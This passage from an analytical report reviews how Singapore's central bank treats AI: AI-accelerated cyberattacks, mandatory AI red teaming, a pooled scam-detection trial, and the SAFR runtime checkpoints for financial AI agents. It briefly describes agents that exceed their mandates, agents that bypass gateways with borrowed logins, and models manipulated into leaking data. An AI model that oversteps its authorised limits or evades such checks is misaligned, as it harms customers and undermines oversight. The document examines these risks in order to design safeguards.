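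By November, Chia was applying the concern to finance. In the interview with Tan, he said regulators should aim for a level playing field, so that smaller institutions could also adopt AI and the technology did not entrench the largest ones. He said MAS did not want AI to be "unlevelling competition too much", which implies that some advantage for big firms is acceptable.

Large firms have an advantage because much of the cost of using AI safely does not depend on a firm's size. If a team to test and monitor models costs S$1 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a bank that earns S$1 billion and 10% for a payment firm that earns S$10 million. MAS can reduce this gap by asking less of low-risk firms and by helping small ones through PathFin.ai. It can do much less about the worry Chia raised in May, because no regulator in Singapore can decide how US technology companies share their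 profits or what employers elsewhere pay.

### From easier malware to faster attacks

Chia first warned about AI and cybercrime on 7 May 2024, four months into his job, at a Bank for International Settlements summit. He said AI could "democratise access to malware" and called the contest between attackers and defenders an "arms race on both sides", according to Central Banking's *Central banks prepare for the rise of AI*. At that point he was mainly concerned that AI would let people with little skill launch attacks, though he also mentioned AI-generated scams.

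Two years later he was more worried about speed. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find security flaws by itself. Its rival OpenAI released a model tuned for cyber defence. According to *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (Genesan, 2026), these launches prompted MAS to send an advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April. A MAS spokesman said AI would speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws (Malay Mail, 2026).

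In July, Chia said that AI would uncover many more flaws in banks' software, including software that many institutions share, and that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack would shrink from weeks to days or even hours. Flaws in shared software can threaten financial stability because a single flaw can expose every bank that relies on the same program within the same week. Answering questions in Parliament on 5 May, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said that AI-enabled attacks amplify an existing systemic risk rather than create a new kind of risk. It also said that AI could find in hours, sometimes minutes, flaws that had taken expert teams weeks to find (MDDI, 2026).

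Chia said AI also makes scams more persuasive, because criminals can tailor each message and imitate a real person's face or voice. The ministry cited a 2024 case in which a faked video call from a finance chief led an employee to transfer $25.6 million. But scam cases and losses in Singapore both fell in 2025, for the first time since 2021. Money Lock, which blocks digital transfers out of a protected sum, covered about S$47 billion of customers' money by May 2026, almost double the amount a year earlier. Chia did not say how many scams involved AI, so the fall might mean that the controls are working or that criminals have yet to make full use of the technology. Some controls should work whether or not a scam uses AI. For example, a waiting period before a large transfer gives the victim time to think.

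### What MAS asked of the banks

The April advisory told firms to cover basics such as fixing known flaws quickly and keeping backups that attackers cannot alter, and to use AI in their own defence. On 1 July, MAS began requiring key institutions to carry out AI-assisted red teaming, in which testers attack a firm's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, on critical systems that face the internet. MAS will share the lessons with the rest of the industry, which should help small firms that could not afford such tests. Chia also said key institutions would later have to submit plans for fixing large numbers of flaws and recovering from attacks.

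MAS and the banks also set up a taskforce, which has met since May. Their joint announcement (MAS and ABS, 2026) lists the three large local banks, the stock exchange and two payment system operators as members. The taskforce will test AI security tools and write guidance for the industry.

MAS is running a trial with the police, the government's technology agency and five banks to test whether AI detects more scams when it learns from several banks' combined data. Suppose a victim at one bank sends S$5,000 to an account at a second bank, and the money moves on to a third within minutes. The first bank sees one payment to a new recipient, which is common. A model using data from all three banks might detect that the same account has received money from six strangers that day and passed it all on.

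The trial uses past transactions with account numbers, and MAS describes a safeguard called hashing, which replaces data with a code that can't be directly reversed. The same number always gives the same code, so a model can link an account's transactions across banks without the number. Unless the banks add a secret key, hashing protects account numbers less well than most secrets, because they are short enough for a computer to try every possible one. MAS will delete the data when the trial ends.

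The results should also include how many honest payments the model stops. If 100 of a million transfers are scams, a model that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine transfers will hold up about 1,000 honest payments, or 11 for each scam it catches. In July, Chia said the findings, due in 2027, would help decide whether there was a case for a permanent shared system. Chiang reported that by November, Gan was promising a design study for such a system in early 2027, so MAS may start the study before it knows how well the trial worked.

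### AI against AI, and what it costs

Chia asked banks to use advanced AI mostly so that they can find flaws faster. If attackers can find and use a flaw within hours, a bank that looks for flaws by hand will usually be too late. A bank has an advantage because it can give an AI model its own source code and a full map of its systems, which an outsider would first have to steal. If both sides have equally good models, the bank should be able to find many of its flaws first.

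Banks still have to fix the flaws that AI finds, and Chia acknowledged that system owners worldwide were already struggling with the volume of repairs. If a bank can fix 50 flaws a week and a new AI tool raises the number it finds from 40 to 120, its backlog grows by 70 every week. The bank knows more about its weaknesses but is safer only if it fixes the dangerous ones first. Rushing repairs is also risky, because an untested change can take down a payment system as thoroughly as an attack can. MAS wants banks to repair flaws faster and to test changes before making them, but these demands conflict unless AI speeds up testing too.

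The banks also come to depend on a few AI developers. If most banks use the same model to search for flaws, they will probably miss the same ones. An outside supplier may learn where a bank is weakest, and an AI tool with access to sensitive code gives attackers another target.

Access is an even more basic problem. On 5 May the ministry told Parliament that the Government did not have Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. By early July the US had ordered a bar on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In the same weeks, MAS began requiring key institutions to test their systems with advanced AI. In its reply on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that most users could manage with models already available, but named cybersecurity as one use where frontier models help. A bank can meet MAS's requirement with a slightly weaker model, but it would then be worse off against an attacker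 who has the best one.

The ministry plans to spread the risk by working with several providers. This protects banks against one company's outage or price rise, but much less against action by the US government if most of those providers are American. Banks could instead run open-weight models on their own computers, where no supplier can cut them off. However, attackers can download the same models. The computers also need advanced chips, which companies now need a US licence to export to Singapore.

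## Statements based on industry trials, and the case of AI agents

Many of the statements MAS's leaders have made about AI since 2023 are based on joint projects with industry, because they have to work with banks to learn how the technology behaves inside a bank. Market data can only show them how much money is going into AI. Mohanty began making such statements as chief fintech officer, and Gay continued. By November 2026, Chia was using the projects' results to decide how AI agents should get access to people's money.

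### Mohanty's long game and Project MindForge

In a television interview on 15 November 2023, Mohanty told Bloomberg (2023), "We want to play a long game on this space." He wanted any AI that MAS adopted or promoted to last. He said MAS had learned from digital currencies that bad actors arrive quickly when a country rushes. Singapore had become a centre for digital assets during the Bitcoin boom, before the collapse of two big crypto firms with bases there, Terraform Labs and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital.

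The lesson from crypto applies only partly to AI, because crypto brought new companies into finance, while MAS already supervised the banks adopting AI in 2023. Mohanty's warning fits today's consumer AI agents better, since a company can offer one without being a bank. He was also promoting Singapore in the interview, speaking of "double-digit billion dollar" AI investments that year and potentially thousands of jobs to fill.

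Project MindForge, which MAS had launched in mid-2023, was the long game in practice. The first phase brought MAS together with six banks (Citi, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB), the Association of Banks in Singapore, and three technology companies (Accenture, Google and Microsoft). The MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, a white paper with a foreword by Mohanty, sorts the risks into seven areas:

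| Risk area | An example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | A model learns from internet text that represents some groups poorly |
| Ethics and impact | A chatbot manipulates customers into a choice |
| Accountability and governance | Nobody can say whether the bank or its supplier answers for an error |
| Transparency and explainability | The bank does not know where the training data came from |
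| Legal and regulatory | The model infringes somebody's copyright |
| Monitoring and stability | The model invents a fact and states it with confidence |
| Cyber and data security | An attacker manipulates the model into revealing confidential data |

The consortium also checked the FEAT principles for gaps that generative AI had created, produced a technical design that banks could use with any supplier's model, and built one experimental application. Mohanty said the aim was to address common challenges and "catalyse AI-powered innovation", according to FStech's *Central bank of Singapore develops GenAI risk framework*.

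The seven areas came from consultations and workshops with the members. They are a good list of what experienced people thought could go wrong, but they don't show how often it does. At the time, most financial institutions were using generative AI only for internal, low-risk tasks, so there were few failures to count. The white paper itself described the technology's risks as "not fully known, controllable or capable of being deployed responsibly".

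One of its suggested uses was to have generative AI explain to customers why the bank had refused them a loan. The customer would get a clear letter, but the generative model might make up a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A bank would need to check each letter against the factors the lending model used.

### Gay's claim that regulation is an advantage

By June 2025 Gay had taken over, and he made a bolder claim on a panel at SuperAI, a large AI conference in Singapore. *AI's ethical frontier in finance* (King, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We see regulation not as a constraint, but a strategic advantage." Frontier Enterprise's *The AI tightrope in finance* reports that he also called AI "a really big part of our growth agenda" on the same panel. He explained that after MAS published the FEAT principles, firms kept asking how to apply them, so MAS released an open-source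 toolkit. Firms building generative AI then wanted to know what guardrails they needed, so MAS was writing a playbook.

This supports a modest version of Gay's claim, that firms find clear expectations useful. The stronger version, that regulation gives Singapore an edge over other financial centres, would need evidence that firms chose Singapore for its rules rather than its taxes, staff or location, and Gay offered none. The other panellists agreed with him, but they had little reason to criticise regulation in front of the regulator. One worked for DBS, which MAS supervises, and the other for Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to banks.

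Gay's most useful evidence came from his own work. Before becoming chief fintech officer, he helped build MAS's internal version of ChatGPT, which runs on a model MAS hosts itself. MAS also has a system that scans the news and sends management automatic alerts every morning. A supervisor who has had to fix such a tool will probably ask banks better questions. But a bad payment can cost a customer their savings, which is far more serious than the few minutes an official loses to a bad news summary.

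The playbook became the MindForge AI Risk Management Toolkit, which MAS published in March 2026. By then the consortium had 24 members, including insurers and capital markets firms. According to FF News' *MAS Partners Industry to Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit has a detailed handbook and case studies in which firms describe what they tried and learned. Gay called it "a major step forward" and said BuildFin.ai would be the foundation for the next phase, with a group working on newer technologies such as AI agents.

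The handbook's four parts match those of the draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which MAS had not yet made final. This let firms start preparing early. It also meant that some firms that would have to follow the Guidelines were writing the manual for them while MAS was still considering what to require.

### Spreading what works, and the objection to MAS's double role

A small insurer benefits little from a trial at DBS unless someone shares the results. According to Goh (2026), in *New institute to help financial sector adopt AI and implement new technologies*, PathFin.ai does this by giving firms a shared platform for developing and checking uses of AI, and it had more than 200 participating institutions by June 2026.

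*MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026), an alert from the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes the institute's four functions. The institute will keep a library of tested uses and instructions for deploying them, organise joint projects, run sandboxes, and write toolkits, including a guide to deploying AI agents safely. A small firm could look up a use that others have tested, try it in a sandbox and follow a guide to install it, which would cost far less than working everything out alone.

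This adds to the worry that MAS may go easy on the firms it supervises, because it now also writes guidance with them. Officials who have spent two years on a project with a bank may be slow to conclude that it was a mistake. Firms may also steer the guidance towards controls they already have. The first MindForge white paper, which called itself "a private sector perspective", cited a forecast by Accenture that banking could see a 30% gain in employee productivity by 2028. Accenture was a member of the consortium and sells AI services.

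MAS's answer is to keep setting policy and writing rules while the institute works with industry on adoption. So far, there is little separation between the two. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that the institute's interim chief executive, Alan Lim, heads MAS's financial infrastructure and AI office. MAS also has seats on the institute's board, alongside financial institutions, technology firms and academics. About two weeks after the institute opened, it and MAS jointly announced a set of AI initiatives (MAS (2026)).

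MAS's decisions are better evidence than its organisation chart of whether it simply does what the industry wants, and they suggest that it does not. MAS conceded up to two years for firms to meet the Guidelines. But it refused to exempt them from responsibility for AI that their suppliers use, though most of ASIFMA's members had asked for this, and it required key institutions to carry out AI-assisted attacks on their own systems. *MAS strengthens board with Loh Khum Yean appointment* (Srinivasan, 2026) described MAS in October as tightening its oversight of AI.

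A narrower worry is that firms will help define good practice for themselves, because MAS plans to update the MindForge handbook to reflect its supervisory expectations. Firms know the systems best, and the handbook would probably be worse without them. But neither the consortium nor the groups that MAS named for the institute's board include consumers, who bear many of the losses when a control fails. Adding a few consumer representatives would take little effort.

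### Chia on agents that hold the keys

Chia discussed AI agents in his keynote at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026. "We are at an early stage of agentic use," he said, but adoption could grow rapidly. Some people were already giving agents the login details for their financial accounts. He advised against this because there was "insufficient assurance of safety", according to Tan (2026), in *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*.

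An agent with a customer's login can do everything the customer can. Someone who wants help paying a S$90 phone bill may also be giving the agent the power to empty the account. The bank sees a correct password and may assume that the customer is logging in. Chia said that a bank cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its instructions. He asked who is responsible if the agent gets a transaction wrong or exceeds the customer's instructions, and he left the question open.

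His proposed solution builds on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that MAS published with financial institutions and fintech firms on 3 July 2026. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains how it works. The agent first declares what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint confirms that the agent is on a register, then looks up the applicable rules, which can come from the law, the bank's policies or the customer's instructions. It then blocks the action, sends it to a person, carries it out automatically, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

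A firm can build these steps into a new agent or put a gateway in front of an existing one to intercept its requests, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway matters because many firms will buy agents they cannot modify. But it only works if every request goes through it, and an agent with a stolen or borrowed password could bypass it.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will require.

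Chia drew several lessons from its first phase, which Goh reported. An agent needs enough autonomy to be useful, but within clear boundaries. Somebody has to establish the agent's identity and its authority to act for the user. The user's instructions should state which actions the agent may take, with any limits and conditions. Chia's general rule was that controls should increase as an agent gains freedom and its actions can have larger effects, which is risk-proportionate regulation applied to agents.

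The next phase will produce a "Know Your Agent" protocol, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks make when they open accounts. A bank would use it to learn an agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, its origin and its reliability. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel, so the customer would not need to share a password.

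Reliability will be the hardest of these to establish. A supplier may update an agent's underlying model overnight without changing the agent's identity, and an agent that pays bills well may be poor at choosing investments. The protocol may also have competition. IT Finanzmagazin's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa, which all contributed case studies to SAFR, are working on their own Know Your Agent framework. If the two are incompatible, a shopper's agent might satisfy the card network and still fail the bank's check.

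### A treasury agent with a S$2 million limit

MAS and the institute will set up a sandbox that combines agents with programmable money (digital money that can carry conditions on its use). The sandbox will start with two uses. In payment services, customers' agents could pay with tokenised deposits (bank deposits held as digital tokens) or stablecoins (privately issued tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency). Banks and payment firms would verify each agent and apply risk controls before the payment went through. In corporate treasury management, an agent could monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move money. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction.

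This example uses invented figures and assumes that the sandbox works similarly to SAFR. A food importer lets an agent move up to S$2 million a day between the importer's own accounts at one bank. The agent is not allowed to pay anyone else.

On Monday morning the agent detects that the payroll account is S$600,000 short, with wages due at noon. It proposes moving that sum from the sales account and attaches the payroll schedule as evidence. The bank's checkpoint confirms that this is the importer's registered agent, that the importer owns both accounts, and that the day's total would be S$600,000. The transfer goes through automatically, and the log records it.

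That afternoon the agent proposes to move S$1.7 million into an account that pays more interest. The transfer would bring the day's total to S$2.3 million, which is over the S$2 million daily limit. A checkpoint that looked at each transfer separately would allow it. Because this checkpoint uses the day's total, it either blocks the transfer or sends it to the importer's treasurer, depending on what the company and the bank agreed. If the treasurer approves it, the log records the treasurer's decision.

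The checks work well here because the agent broke a rule that software can test. But on Tuesday the agent misreads the due date on a supplier's bill and locks S$900,000 into a one-month deposit. The importer owns the deposit account too, and the sum is within the limit, so every check passes. The importer then pays the supplier late and owes a S$15,000 penalty.

The importer could blame the company that made the agent. That company might reply that the importer chose the mandate and could have barred month-long deposits. The bank followed the rules, but the importer might argue that the bank should have noticed a large bill coming due. Even Monday's excessive transfer could cause a dispute if the checkpoint had failed to add up the day's total, because the agent would have broken its mandate and the bank would have allowed it. The log would help establish what happened, but a contract, a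 court or a new rule would still have to determine who pays.

NTU (2026), a Singapore university's account of a discussion on agents, describes a similar case in which an agent met its objective but left its owner with 900 surplus pens to sell. A spending cap limits the damage from this kind of mistake but doesn't prevent it.

### Menon's human yardstick and Gan's missions

Two days before Chia's keynote, Menon compared agents with human portfolio managers. He noted that a family office, which manages one rich family's money, does not approve every trade by an outside manager (Tan). It sets a mandate and lets the manager work within it. Menon was therefore asking for strict limits rather than human approval of every action, which is close to Chia's position. He also offered five pillars for governing agents, under the acronym "ALPHA".

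Comparing an agent with a person is easy for a client to understand, but the same limits can allow much more damage when the agent works faster. A manager who may trade up to S$100,000 at a time and makes ten trades a day could misplace at most S$1 million in a day. An agent with the same limit that makes 1,000 trades could misplace S$100 million before anyone checks. Menon himself said that agents' speed and independence create risks that existing safeguards may not contain. An agent therefore often needs tighter limits than a person, including caps on its daily total and trading speed. Chia's rule handles this better because it takes the possible impact into account.

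On 18 November, Gan announced three National AI Missions for Financial Services, including one on AI agents. The first, on financial crime, builds on the trial in which five banks combine their data. The second aims to get more credit to small and medium-sized businesses by giving lenders richer data and AI to analyse it. The third aims to let agents make transactions safely. Gan said that agents must work within defined authority and limits, and that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf (Chiang).

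Gan's statement partly answers Chia's question. Under it, the importer in the example could not tell its unpaid supplier to take the matter up with the agent. The statement does not settle whether the importer can recover the S$15,000 from the agent's maker or the bank, and it offers little guidance for a consumer, who is neither an institution nor an enterprise.

For the second mission, Singapore will invite AI companies to test their tools on synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real records. This protects borrowers' privacy and lets start-ups take part without access to a bank's files. But synthetic businesses don't repay or default on real loans. If the data imitates past lending, a tool can score well by copying past lenders, including their habit of turning down small firms with short records. Finding out whether AI can spot good borrowers whom banks have missed requires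 lending to some of them and seeing whether they repay.

### What willing firms can teach MAS

Trials are a good way to find practical problems. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system will soon learn if the checkpoint is too slow, the register is out of date, or the rules send staff so many transfers that they approve them without reading them. MAS can learn about these problems from a few firms, but could not have learned about them from a consultation paper.

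A sandbox trial can miss rare failures. Suppose a sandbox handles 10,000 agent payments without a serious error. If the true error rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.9997 to the power of 10,000), so the trial cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At a million payments a day, that rate would mean 300 serious errors. This calculation also assumes that the payments in the trial resemble those in ordinary use, and they probably won't. The SAFR case studies came from firms such as Visa, Mastercard, OCBC and Manulife, which have large technology teams and chose to take part. A small payment firm with two engineers may install the same checkpoint badly, and criminals have more reason to attack a system once it handles real money.

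Small trials, such as a sandbox with a few companies, also cannot show what happens when agents are widely used. According to NTU's account, agents that each behave as intended can still cause trouble together, and it is then harder to say who is accountable. If thousands of treasury agents read the same rumour about a bank and each moved its company's cash within its daily limit, the bank could face a run in minutes without any agent breaking a rule. MAS could study this with simulations instead.

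Success in a trial does not guarantee that firms will use the product. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Force Finance to Fix the Sandbox Problem* (2026) describes finance AI that works in the pilot but stalls in wider business use. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims of AI adoption with caution because there is no clear way to define adoption or measure the return. MAS's announcement of SAFR, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), likewise gives no figures to support its claims that agents make payments more efficient and compliance reviews faster.

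Chia expects the sandbox to provide "important lessons on the benefits and safeguards" of agent transactions. Those lessons would be much more useful if MAS published how many transfers the checkpoints wrongly allowed or blocked, how often staff had to step in, and which firms dropped out and why. MAS could also recruit some small firms that would not have volunteered, and pay outsiders to try to trick the agents before customers rely on them.
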